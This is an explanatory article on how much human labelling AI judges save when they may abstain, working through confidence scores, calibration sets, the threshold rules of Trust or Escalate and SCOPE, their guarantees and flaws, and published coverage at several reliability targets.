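# How much human labelling AI judges save when they may abstain and must meet a fixed reliability target

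## What an abstaining judge does and how its savings are measured

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models, usually by choosing the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use AI judges to rank chatbots, to check whether a new version of a model improves on the last one, and to label the preference data used to train models. Human annotators used to do much of this work, and developers still check AI judges against human verdicts. An abstaining judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough and leaves the remaining items to people. How much human labelling this saves depends on the reliability the user requires, since a judge that must agree with people on 95% of its verdicts will usually pass back more items than one that must agree on 75%.

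### From human votes to AI judges

People mostly ask chatbots open-ended things. A request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no single right answer that a program could check, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are little help. The judging therefore falls to human readers, who are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could judge in their place. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers that six models had given to the same 80 questions. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%.

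The practice has since become routine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general overview, presents it as a way to evaluate large sets of answers without human annotation. A typical recent use is in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026), where the open model Qwen2.5-32B compared pairs of answers to 500 prompts. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. In this unfiltered AI judging, every pair gets a result, which is used regardless of the judge's confidence.

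Its weakness is that it includes the judge's errors along with its correct verdicts. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), several AI judges matched the majority human preference on between 71.5% and 84.2% of pairs of summaries, so even the best judge disagreed with the majority on roughly one pair in six. Some errors have little to do with the quality of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two nearly identical answers, a deliberately hard test, swapping their order changed the outcome 35% of the time.

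But the errors are not spread evenly across items. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two competing models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. Abstention is an attempt to separate the easy comparisons from the hard ones using a number computed for each item, so that a user can keep the judge's verdicts on the easy ones and send the hard ones to a person.

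### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reproduces two chatbot answers to the question of who "Nicola Tesla" is. The first answer reads, in full, "A great electrical engineer". The second is a paragraph about Tesla's work on radio and alternating current. An AI judge has to pick one and give its choice a confidence score.

There are several ways to compute such a score. The one that Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, propose is easy to follow by hand. Their prompt instructs the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to disregard the order and length of the answers, and to reply with only the letter of the better one. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B"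 and rescale the two to sum to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the paragraph about Tesla gets 0.97. The researchers then swap the two answers and run the judge again, and this time the paragraph gets 0.93. The average, p̄ = 0.95, is above one half, so the verdict goes to the paragraph. The same average supplies the score, through the formula for binary entropy:

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

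Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when all the probability is on one answer and highest, at ln 2 or about 0.69, when p̄ is one half. At p̄ = 0.95 it is about 0.20. The larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄, here 0.95, ranks the items in the same order of certainty and is easier to read as confidence. If the threshold on that scale is 0.90, the verdict stands and nobody needs to look at the pair.

Suppose instead that the judge favours whichever answer comes first. It gives the paragraph a probability of 0.15 when it is shown second and 0.95 when it is shown first. Each run looks confident on its own, but the average is 0.55 and its entropy is close to the maximum, so the judge abstains and the pair goes to a person.

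In the actual experiment, Mistral-7B, the smallest of Jung and colleagues' three judges, accepted the Tesla pair and picked the paragraph. All the human annotators picked it too, although it refers to Tesla, a man, as "she" throughout. The method therefore controls agreement with human labels, and people sometimes prefer a fuller answer to an accurate one.

In another published example, the system abstained on two summaries of a Reddit post about an ex-boyfriend who had stopped replying, although three quarters of the human votes went to the same summary. Yet it did not abstain on two summaries about a teenager's first credit card, where only 60% of the votes agreed. A confidence score sorts items by difficulty on average, but it can be badly wrong about any one of them.

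### Coverage and agreement on ten items

Accepted items are those on which the judge gives a verdict, and coverage is their share of all items. Risk is the share of accepted verdicts that disagree with the human label, so abstentions don't count as errors. The user sets a target agreement level, 1 − α, which is the share of accepted verdicts that must match the human label. A target of 90% means α = 0.10.

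Here are ten invented items in order of confidence. The last two columns give the coverage and agreement if the threshold is set at that row, so the judge accepts that item and all those above it.

| Item | Confidence | Matches human label? | Coverage | Agreement on accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.96 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.93 | yes | 30% | 100% |
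| 4 | 0.90 | yes | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.86 | no | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.81 | yes | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.75 | yes | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.68 | no | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.60 | yes | 90% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.53 | no | 100% | 70% |

Without abstention, this judge agrees with people on 70% of items. A user who wants 80% can set the threshold at 0.75 and accept seven items, of which six match. A user who wants 90% has to set it at 0.90 and accept four, so three more items need human labels. Agreement generally falls as coverage grows, but it rises from 80% to 86% between the fifth item and the seventh because two correct verdicts follow a wrong one.

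The order of the verdicts matters as much as the number of errors. If the three wrong verdicts were at the bottom of the list, the judge would be no more accurate overall, but it could accept seven items instead of four and still meet a 90% target.

Filling in the third column requires human labels. The user therefore has people label a sample of items, the calibration set, chooses the threshold on that sample, and then applies it to unlabelled items. By chance, the judge may look better on this sample than it is, so Jung and colleagues also fix an error level, δ, which is the permitted probability that the chosen threshold misses the target for this reason. To test whether a method meets this guarantee, researchers take fully human-labelled data and split it at random many times into calibration and test items. The guarantee success rate is the share of splits in which the accepted verdicts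 meet the target on the test items. With δ = 0.1, it should be about 90% or higher.

### The two main studies

Most of the coverage figures in the following sections come from these two papers. *Trust or Escalate*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses a cascade of judges. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair moves to GPT-3.5-turbo and then to GPT-4-turbo, and the system abstains only if none of the three is confident enough. Jung and colleagues compute confidence by prompting a judge several times, usually five, each time with a different set of example preferences from human annotators, and averaging the resulting probabilities. Confidence drops if these simulated annotators disagree. The calibration set usually has 500 items (392 for the smaller Auto-J dataset), δ is 0.1, and the results are averages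 over 1,000 random splits.

*SCOPE* (Badshah and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses one judge at a time. The main experiments cover Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 70 billion. They take 2,000 items per dataset and split them in half 1,000 times, so each threshold is set using 1,000 human labels. The guarantee has no δ because it limits the average risk over possible calibration sets, not the risk for any single set.

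Between them the studies draw on seven datasets:

- Chatbot Arena holds votes by visitors to a public website, who compare answers from two anonymous models to a question of their own; Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported more than 240,000 votes.
- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, from creative writing to mathematics, with about 3,000 expert votes on the answers.
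- RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer.
- TL;DR, from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), records which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred.
- Auto-J, from Li and colleagues, in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, is a test set for AI judges that covers 58 kinds of scenario.
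- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one on 350 hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, by Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, contains 166,800 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, on prompts built around 19 categories of harm.

"Agreement with people" means slightly different things across these datasets. The JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct, regardless of which one people prefer, and nearly half of RewardBench compares correct mathematics or code with a faulty version. Humans and AI jointly annotated PKU-SafeRLHF. Badshah and colleagues report 2,000 items for JudgeBench, as for every other dataset, but Tan and colleagues describe 350 pairs and another 270 in a side experiment, so the JudgeBench results from Badshah and colleagues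 deserve some caution.

Ties are a bigger concern. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to Chatbot Arena can also vote for a tie or for "both are bad". But Badshah and colleagues drop tied items before they begin, and only one of Jung and colleagues' three datasets, Auto-J, has a tie label. Someone with a fresh batch of answers cannot drop the ties, because nobody knows which pairs are tied until a person has looked at them. Coverage on a fresh batch could well be lower than the published figures, judging by how far agreement fell in Zheng and colleagues' data once ties counted.

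All the judges in both studies are also older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so the studies' coverage figures apply only to those judges. Judges can differ widely in accuracy. With the same judging prompt on JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the *SCOPE* judges, was right on 52% of pairs, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, was right on 81%.

### Why coverage is not yet labour saved

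Neither study measured whether 60% coverage cuts human work by 60%. Both recorded how often the judge abstained, but neither timed people reviewing the abstained items. Jung and colleagues paid 21 annotators $15 an hour to find out how far humans agree among themselves, with three to five people judging each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. The cost savings in their paper come from lower fees for calling OpenAI's models.

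Labour saved will normally be less than coverage, because people have to label the calibration set as well as the abstained items, which probably take longer than average. The majority choice took an average of 90.2% of the human votes on pairs the judges accepted, and 81.5% on pairs where they abstained. A pair that divides people may take longer to read, and a careful team may want a second or third opinion on it. Suppose coverage is 60% and each remaining pair takes 1.5 times as long as an average one. People then still put in 60% of the original hours (0.4 × 1.5), so the saving is 40% before counting the calibration labels. The factor of 1.5 is invented, and neither study reports a measured one.

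## How a reliability target becomes a confidence threshold

Both main studies add a safety margin when they set the threshold. Without one, the rule would be to go down the ranked list of calibration items and stop at the last point where agreement is still at least 90%. Agreement on the sample would then only just meet the target, so the true figure may well be below it. When Jung and colleagues tried this rule with GPT-4-turbo as the judge on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, it met a 90% target in only 47.5% of random splits. Adding a margin reduces coverage, because agreement on the calibration items has to be higher than the target before the judge may accept anything.

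### The exact binomial test

*Trust or Escalate* works through a list of thresholds from strict to lenient, starting at about 0.999. At each threshold the procedure has three steps:

1. Count the calibration items with confidence at or above the threshold (m), and the disagreements with the human label among them (k).
2. Compute an upper bound on the true risk from m, k and the error level δ.
3. If the bound is no higher than α, move down to the next threshold. Otherwise stop, and keep the last threshold that passed.

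The upper bound in step 2 is

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(m, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

where Bin(m, R) is the number of disagreements in m items if each one has probability R of being a disagreement. In words, R⁺ is the highest true risk that could still plausibly have produced so few errors. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound, and it is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself and no approximation to it.

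With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.1, a threshold at which the judge disagrees with people on 6% of the accepted calibration items can pass or fail, depending on the number of items. If there are 12 disagreements in 200 items, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 8.8% and the threshold passes. If there are 3 in 50, the bound is 12.9% and it fails.

A judge with a true risk of exactly 10% would make 12 or fewer errors in 200 items only 3.2% of the time. That is less than δ, so luck is a poor explanation for such a good result. But the same judge would make 3 or fewer errors in 50 items 25% of the time (0.5% for none, 2.9% for one, 7.8% for two and 13.9% for three), so that result is only weak evidence that a judge is good enough.

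A cascade needs a stricter test, because each judge has its own threshold and any of them could be wrong. Jung and colleagues divide δ by the number of judges, which gives about 0.033 each for three judges. They calibrate the judges in order, each on the calibration items that earlier judges left undecided. At a 90% target, the smaller δ cuts the number of errors a judge may make in 200 accepted items from 14 to 12.

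### The fewest labels that can certify a target

Even a perfect record proves little if it is short. A judge with true risk α makes no errors in m items with probability (1 − α)^m, and the test passes only once this falls to δ or below. The fewest error-free accepted items that can certify a target are therefore

m = ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up.

With δ = 0.1 and no disagreements, the minimum is 22 items for a 90% target, 45 for 95% and 230 for 99%. A single disagreement raises the minimum for 99% to 388. In a three-judge cascade, where δ is a third as large, the minimums with no disagreements are 33, 67 and 339 for the same three targets.

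Only accepted items count towards this requirement, so the calibration set usually has to be larger. If only a fifth of items have high enough confidence, getting 230 accepted items takes 1,150 human labels. With 200 labels and a 99% target, even a judge that agreed with every human label would have zero coverage. The cause would be too few labels, though a team could easily blame the judge.

Very few items may have a confidence of 0.999, and if fewer than 22 do, the same arithmetic means the first test must fail at a 90% target. Read literally, the published rule would then stop without choosing a threshold, since it requires every stricter threshold to pass too. In practice, the list has to start at a lower threshold. The user should choose that starting point before looking at the calibration results, for example by scoring a separate batch of unlabelled items, which requires no human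 work.

### SCOPE's running total

Badshah and colleagues use a simpler rule. Go down the ranked calibration items and keep a running total, adding 1 − α for each disagreement and subtracting α for each match. At a 90% target a disagreement costs 0.9 and a match earns back 0.1. SCOPE chooses the most lenient threshold at which

Σ (error − α) ≤ −1

where the sum runs over the accepted calibration items and error is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for a match. If no threshold satisfies this, the judge abstains on everything.

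The condition is equivalent to k ≤ αm − 1. Its safety margin is therefore one disagreement, however many items the judge accepts, while the exact test's margin grows with the square root of m. The table shows the maximum number of disagreements each rule allows at a 90% target, with δ = 0.1 for a single judge under the exact test.

| Accepted calibration items | Exact binomial test | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
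| 10 | cannot pass | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 (2%) | 4 (8%) |
| 200 | 14 (7%) | 19 (9.5%) |
| 1,000 | 87 (8.7%) | 99 (9.9%) |

SCOPE can certify a target after 1/α error-free items, which is 10 for 90%, 20 for 95% and 100 for 99%. It also continues past the first failure. If the total rises above −1 after a few disagreements but comes back down further along the list, SCOPE uses the later, more lenient threshold.

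The ten invented items in the earlier table show how much the rules can differ on a small sample. At a 75% target, taking the threshold directly from the sample accepts nine items, of which seven match. SCOPE's total reaches −1 after the first four items, which all match, and does not return to that value, so it accepts four. The exact test would need nine error-free items, so it accepts none.

The rules differ so much because they offer different guarantees. With δ = 0.1, the exact test should yield a threshold whose true risk is within the target for at least 90% of calibration sets, while SCOPE limits only the average risk over calibration sets. With a guarantee on the average, one team's threshold may give 92% agreement and another's 88%. That may be fine for an organisation that recalibrates every week and cares about the long run, but a team that calibrates once keeps whichever threshold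 it gets.

### What the stronger promise costs in coverage

Jung and colleagues compared several threshold rules on TL;DR at a 90% target, over 1,000 random splits:

| Threshold rule | Judge | Coverage | Guarantee success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% |
| Accept at confidence 0.90 or more, no calibration | GPT-4-turbo | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Accept at confidence 0.90 or more, no calibration | Cascade | 64.6% | 0% |
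| Fitted to the sample, no margin | Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 54.7% |
| Fitted to the sample, no margin | GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.4% | 79.0% |
| Fitted to the sample, no margin | GPT-4-turbo | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Exact binomial test | Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Coverage drops by two points between the fitted threshold and the tested system, from 57.7% to 55.7%, and the success rate nearly doubles. The margin alone may reduce coverage by more than this, since the fitted threshold uses only GPT-4-turbo, while the tested system has three models, and the extra models may make up for some of the loss. On Chatbot Arena, at an 85% target, the tested cascade covered slightly more than the fitted GPT-4-turbo (63.2% against 60.9%), which cannot be due to the margin alone because a margin does not raise coverage.

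The 42.0% in the second row is also hard to believe. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on at most 79% of TL;DR items in the same paper. Even if all its correct verdicts were among the 89.6% it accepted, agreement on those items would have been at most about 88%, so it should hardly ever have met a 90% target.

A fairer estimate of how many correct answers the exact bound loses comes from outside AI judging. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), the paper from which SCOPE takes its rule, compared the exact bound with the −1 rule on the same confidence scores. Eight language models answered trivia questions, with about 4,000 questions used for calibration, and the paper reported the share of each model's correct answers that each rule kept. At a 90% target, the −1 rule kept up to 8 percentage points more than the exact bound; for Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 83% to 89%. At a 95% target,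 the share for the same model rose from 39% to 49%. At targets of 80% and below, both rules kept everything. The exact bound's margin is wider on smaller samples, so the gap would probably be larger with the few hundred calibration labels that are usual for AI judges.

A cruder bound could give even worse results. Wang and colleagues also tried Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that ignores the shape of the binomial distribution, and at 95% it gave no usable threshold for four of the eight models.

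Badshah and colleagues report a much bigger advantage for their own method, SCOPE. On MT-Bench at a 90% target, it covered between 25% and 54% of items, depending on the judge, against 17% to 23% for their version of *Trust or Escalate*. Most of this difference probably comes from the confidence score rather than the threshold rule. They gave the older method a score based on five votes, which can take only three values (0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), so there were only three distinct thresholds to choose from.

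### Does the exact test need well-ordered confidence?

Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds one at a time from highest to lowest, on the grounds that risk tends to rise as the threshold falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, treat this as an assumption the guarantee relies on and show that it can fail. With GPT-4 as the judge, they grouped items by confidence and found that agreement with people did not always rise with confidence. If the guarantee did rely on this assumption, it would be in doubt, since few confidence scores rank items perfectly.

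Fixed-sequence testing checks a list of thresholds in order and stops at the first failure, so it can select a bad threshold, one whose true risk is above α, only if the first bad threshold on the list passes. The exact test passes any given bad threshold with probability at most δ, so the chance of selecting one is also at most δ, however risk varies across the rest of the list. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learn then Test* that the procedure is valid for any ordering of the thresholds, as long as the user settles the ordering before seeing the calibration data.

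This misunderstanding is easy to make, partly because *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, introduces fixed-sequence testing as an improvement for the case where risk moves in one direction. Jung and colleagues' proof does not clear it up. It shows that the bound holds for a threshold chosen in advance, then substitutes the threshold chosen from the data without explaining why this is allowed. Their conclusion is right for a single judge, but it needs the argument above.

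Badly ordered confidence reduces coverage. Suppose a judge is overconfident at the very top, so that the 10% of items it is most confident about have a risk of 12%, while the top 50% have a risk of 7%. At a 90% target, the procedure will most likely stop at the first threshold and accept nothing, although a lower threshold would have met the target and covered half the items.

*Learn then Test* partly remedies this by starting at several points on the list and dividing δ between them. With five starting points, each test runs at δ = 0.02, and the minimum number of error-free items needed for a 90% target rises from 22 to 38. Treating every threshold as a separate test (the Bonferroni correction) raises the minimum further, to 66 for a list of 100 thresholds. Jin and colleagues address the cause by training a small neural network to rank items better. They report higher success rates with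 competitive coverage.

A subtler weakness of the cascade is that Jung and colleagues' proof treats the items that reach the second judge as a fresh sample. They are not quite one, because the first judge's threshold determines which items those are, and the procedure chose that threshold using the same human labels. The effect is probably small. Separate labels for each judge would remove it but would require more human labelling.

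### The gap in SCOPE's proof

SCOPE's guarantee assumes that the n calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that any of these n + 1 items was equally likely to be the new one. An item's loss is error − α if the judge accepts the item and 0 if the judge abstains. The proof must show that the new item's expected loss is at most zero. Its central step equates this expected loss with the expected average loss of all n + 1 items, at the threshold fitted to the n calibration items. Wang and colleagues' proof has the same step.

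Exchangeability does not imply that the new item's expected loss equals the average over all n + 1 items. The n calibration items helped to choose the threshold and the new item did not, so they are no longer interchangeable once the threshold is set. If the equality held, the new item's expected loss would also equal the average over the n calibration items alone. The threshold would then have to work as well on new items as on the items used to pick it, and a safety margin is supposed to correct that optimistic assumption.

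*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives the correct identity. It uses n + 1 thresholds, each fitted with one item left out, and averages each item's loss at the threshold fitted without it. SCOPE builds on standard conformal risk control, in which the loss can only fall as the rule becomes more cautious, and this is enough to make the proof valid. SCOPE's own loss can move in either direction. When the threshold loosens and lets in a new item, the loss falls by α if the verdict is correct and rises by 1 − α if it is wrong.

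A small counterexample shows that the theorem fails, not only its proof. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of items regardless of its confidence, and the target is 90%. In at least 0.8¹⁰ (about 11%) of calibration sets, its ten most confident verdicts are all correct by luck, so the total reaches −1 and SCOPE finds a threshold. Each verdict the judge then accepts has a 20% chance of being wrong. When SCOPE finds no threshold, the judge accepts nothing, so those calibrations add no correct verdicts to offset the errors, and the risk among accepted verdicts is 20%, twice the permitted level. The exact test can also accept this judge, but in at most 10% of calibrations, which its guarantee allows.

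Real judges have more informative scores than this, and their excess errors depend on how stable the threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one calibration item is removed. For the plain rule without the −1, Angelopoulos bounds the excess errors at 2(1 − α)E[K]/(n + 1) per incoming item, for α below one half. If K averaged 5 (an invented figure) with 1,000 calibration items and a 90% target (α = 0.1), the bound would be 0.9% of incoming items, or 1.8 percentage points of extra risk among accepted items at 50% coverage.

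Angelopoulos calibrated an image classifier on 1,000 items from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The plain rule fell just short of its 90% target, a version corrected for instability slightly exceeded it, and *Learn then Test* was the most conservative of the three.

In the worst case, however, the error rate can exceed the target by much more. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that the excess can be on the order of √(log m / n) when the user chooses among m thresholds with n calibration items. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 items, this is about 0.07 before a constant factor, which is most of the 0.10 error rate that a 90% target allows.

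### What the measured risks show

In the experiments, SCOPE is far from this worst case. At a 90% target, Badshah and colleagues measured average risks between 9.7% and 9.9% for all twelve combinations of four judges and three main datasets. The threshold rule works as an approximation, even though the theorem behind it is false as stated.

The reported average risks are slightly too low because they seem to count a split in which the judge accepts nothing as having zero risk. The paper's tables list a risk of 0.000 where coverage is 0.000. The theorem concerns only accepted verdicts, so the averages should exclude such splits. Including them makes little difference for a judge that always accepts hundreds of items, but it matters a lot for Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBench, where average coverage was 2.3% and the reported risk of 5.2% probably includes many splits with no accepted verdicts.

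The average can meet the target even when many individual splits miss it. For Skywork-Critic, an open model trained for judging, the average risk on MT-Bench was 9.8%, just under the 10% that a 90% target allows, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If the results are roughly bell-shaped, nearly half of the splits missed the target. Some of that spread comes from noise in the test items rather than from the threshold, but a user with one calibration set would still have close to an even chance of missing the target, much as with the fitted GPT-4-turbo threshold on TL;DR.

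With the exact test, Jung and colleagues' cascade was designed to meet its reliability target in at least 90% of splits, and it did. It met a 90% target in 90.8% of splits on TL;DR, an 85% target in 91.0% on Chatbot Arena and an 80% target in 90.2% on Auto-J. These figures may slightly understate how often the thresholds were good enough. The researchers checked each threshold on a finite test set, so a good threshold could fail by chance. The calibration and test sets also came from the same pool, so an unusually easy calibration set left harder items for the test.

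## How coverage shrinks as the target rises

Once a team has picked a judge and a threshold rule, the target is the setting it can still change freely. Changing it by five points can change coverage by more than forty points. The table gives coverage at each target in three published series.

| Target | Cascade, Chatbot Arena | Qwen-7B, MT-Bench | Llama-70B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | | |
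| 75% | 91.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 80% | 72.1% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 85% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 90% | 31.8% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 95% | | 1.8% | 7.2% |

The first series comes from Jung and colleagues, who split the Chatbot Arena data so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and the test items. This made coverage somewhat lower than on a random split. The other two come from Badshah and colleagues, who applied SCOPE to their smallest and largest judges. Coverage also drops sharply at 95% outside preference judging. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge checked answers to trivia questions, and its coverage fell from 78% at a 90% target to 21% at 95%.

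The mix of judges in the cascade changes somewhat with the target. At a looser target, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo can accept more pairs, so fewer reach GPT-4-turbo. At the 70% target, the cascade accepted every pair and agreed with people 73.4% of the time, while GPT-4-turbo alone reached about 78% on an ordinary split. GPT-4-turbo alone could therefore probably have covered almost every pair at a 75% target. The cascade covered 91.4% at that target because its cheaper judges take the easier pairs, leaving GPT-4-turbo to meet the target on the harder ones.

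The agreement figures for this series also seem inconsistent, and one of them is probably wrong. At the 90% target, accepted verdicts matched human judgments 90.1% of the time on average, yet 90.7% of splits met the target. If agreement varied by even one point from split to split, an average that close to the target should leave nearly half of the splits below it. If the 90.7% is wrong, a threshold that met the guarantee would have lower coverage than the table shows.

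### The average accepted item and the last one

A target limits the average risk of the accepted items, so items that pass the threshold can be much riskier than the target, as long as safer items offset them.

The Qwen-7B series shows how much riskier the pairs added by a looser target are, if the risk among all accepted pairs equals the level the target allows. Out of 100 pairs, the judge accepts 24.6 at a 90% target, with about 2.5 errors, and 55.6 at an 85% target, with about 8.3 errors. The 31 added pairs therefore contain about 5.9 errors, a risk of 19%. The same calculation gives a risk of 10% for the pairs added between the 95% and 90% targets, 31% for those between 85% and 80%, and 46% for those between 80% and 75%, where the judge is barely better than chance.

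Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, describe the same problem in statistics, where researchers test many hypotheses at once and limit the share of false discoveries. In some of their simulations, a method that held this share to 5% produced lists whose last discovery was false more than 30% of the time. They argue that whether to include an item should depend on that item's own risk. Suppose one wrong verdict cancels the savings from nine correct ones. At 90% agreement, the accepted verdicts as a group then bring no net benefit, so a user in this position needs a target well above 90%.

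A judge can accept every item when the target is no higher than its overall accuracy. Llama-70B agrees with people on 76.7% of all MT-Bench pairs, so it has complete coverage at a 75% target. Qwen-7B agrees with them on 73.8%, so it just misses complete coverage at that target.

Qwen-7B's published coverage of 99.1% is slightly too high to meet the target. Even if the model was wrong on every pair it abstained on, its risk on the rest would be 25.5%, above the 25% allowed. Badshah and colleagues nevertheless report risks below the target for every judge and dataset.

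### A straight-line model

A simple model gives a rough forecast of coverage from the judge's overall error alone. Rank the items by confidence and suppose that risk rises in a straight line, from zero at the most confident item. Write e for the judge's error rate over all items. A line that starts at zero averages half its final height, so the risk of the least confident item must be 2e. If the judge accepts a share c of the items, the last one it accepts has a risk of 2ec, and the average over all accepted items is ec. Setting this average equal to α gives

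c = α / e

or complete coverage if α is at least e. The last accepted item then has a risk of 2α, so a 90% target lets in verdicts with a 20% chance of being wrong. Each further five points of agreement costs the same amount of coverage, 0.05/e. For a judge that is wrong on a quarter of all items, that is 20 points.

The next table compares the coverage the model predicts with the measured coverage, both in percent. For the cascade, e is 26.6%, its disagreement at the 70% target, where it accepted everything.

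| Judge and dataset | e | 80% target | 85% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, Chatbot Arena | 0.266 | 75 / 72.1 | 56 / 55.4 | 38 / 31.8 | |
| Qwen-14B, Chatbot Arena | 0.210 | | | 48 / 46.6 | |
| Qwen-7B, MT-Bench | 0.262 | 76 / 80.2 | 57 / 55.6 | 38 / 24.6 | 19 / 1.8 |
| Llama-70B, MT-Bench | 0.233 | 86 / 95.0 | 64 / 79.0 | 43 / 54.3 | 21 / 7.2 |

The formula fits the cascade partly by luck, because the mix of judges behind the cascade's overall error changes with the target. A broader check uses the coverage that Badshah and colleagues report at the 90% target for four judges on three datasets. Over these twelve cases, the formula misses by about 7 points on average and by 14 at worst. That is accurate enough for a first estimate, which requires only enough human labels to measure overall error. Coverage varies across datasets along with overall error.

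The prediction is too low in ten of the twelve cases. For these judges, risk seems to stay fairly low over the more confident half of the list and then climb steeply. Llama-70B's risk, calculated as for Qwen-7B above, is about 11% for the pairs added between the 95% and 90% targets, 26% for the next group and 45% for the one after that. When the risk curve falls below the straight line like this, the judge can accept more items before average risk reaches 10%.

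### Confident mistakes

At a 95% target, the model instead greatly overestimates coverage, predicting 21% for Llama-70B when the measured figure is 7.2%. SCOPE's safety margin explains little of this gap. With 1,000 calibration labels, allowing for the margin lowers the prediction only to 19%. Most of the gap must come from the model's assumption that risk starts at zero. If a judge is wrong on 5% of even its most confident verdicts, raising the confidence threshold cannot bring the risk below 5%.

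A judge could make the same number of errors and still reach high coverage if it ranked its correct answers above its wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Such a judge makes no accepted errors until its coverage reaches its overall accuracy, a. Beyond that point, its agreement at coverage c is a/c, so its coverage at a target of 1 − α is a/(1 − α). With Llama-70B's accuracy of 76.7%, perfect ranking would give 85% coverage at a 90% target and 81% at 95%. Raising the target from 90% to 95% would then reduce coverage by 4 points instead of 47.

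Mistakes of this kind are different from general overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are correct. Overconfidence alone does no harm here, since the calibration set shows the real agreement at each threshold. But when wrong verdicts have the same confidence as correct ones, no threshold can separate them.

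An experiment by Badshah and colleagues shows how little it takes. They flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, and Llama-70B's MT-Bench coverage at a 90% target fell from 54.8% to 14.7%. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, a verdict with true risk r appears wrong with probability

r + ε(1 − 2r)

With 5% of the labels flipped, the apparent risk is 10% when the true risk is 5.6%, so the flipped labels in effect raised the target from 90% to about 94%. Badshah and colleagues then measured a risk of 5.3% against clean test labels, which is close to the expected 5.6%. When they flipped 10% of the labels, even a flawless judge would have appeared wrong 10% of the time, and coverage fell to 2.2%. A judge's own mistakes have much the same effect when they are spread evenly across all levels of confidence.

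Disagreement between people also limits how strict a target can be. Chatbot Arena supplies only one vote per pair, and even on the pairs the cascade accepted, about one human vote in ten went against the majority. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would still miss those votes. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because a small panel makes agreement look higher than it is. If three people vote at random between two options, an average of 75% of their votes will match the majority. A 95% target on single-vote labels can therefore be met only on pairs where people agree more than they did on these.

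Newer judges make fewer confident mistakes, but they still make some. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examined verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 3.5% of these verdicts on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench. These confident mistakes made up 41% and 25% of all its errors on the two datasets, and the shares for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were 53% and 68%. With such judges, a 95% target looks realistic on these datasets, but targets of about 98% or 99% remain difficult.

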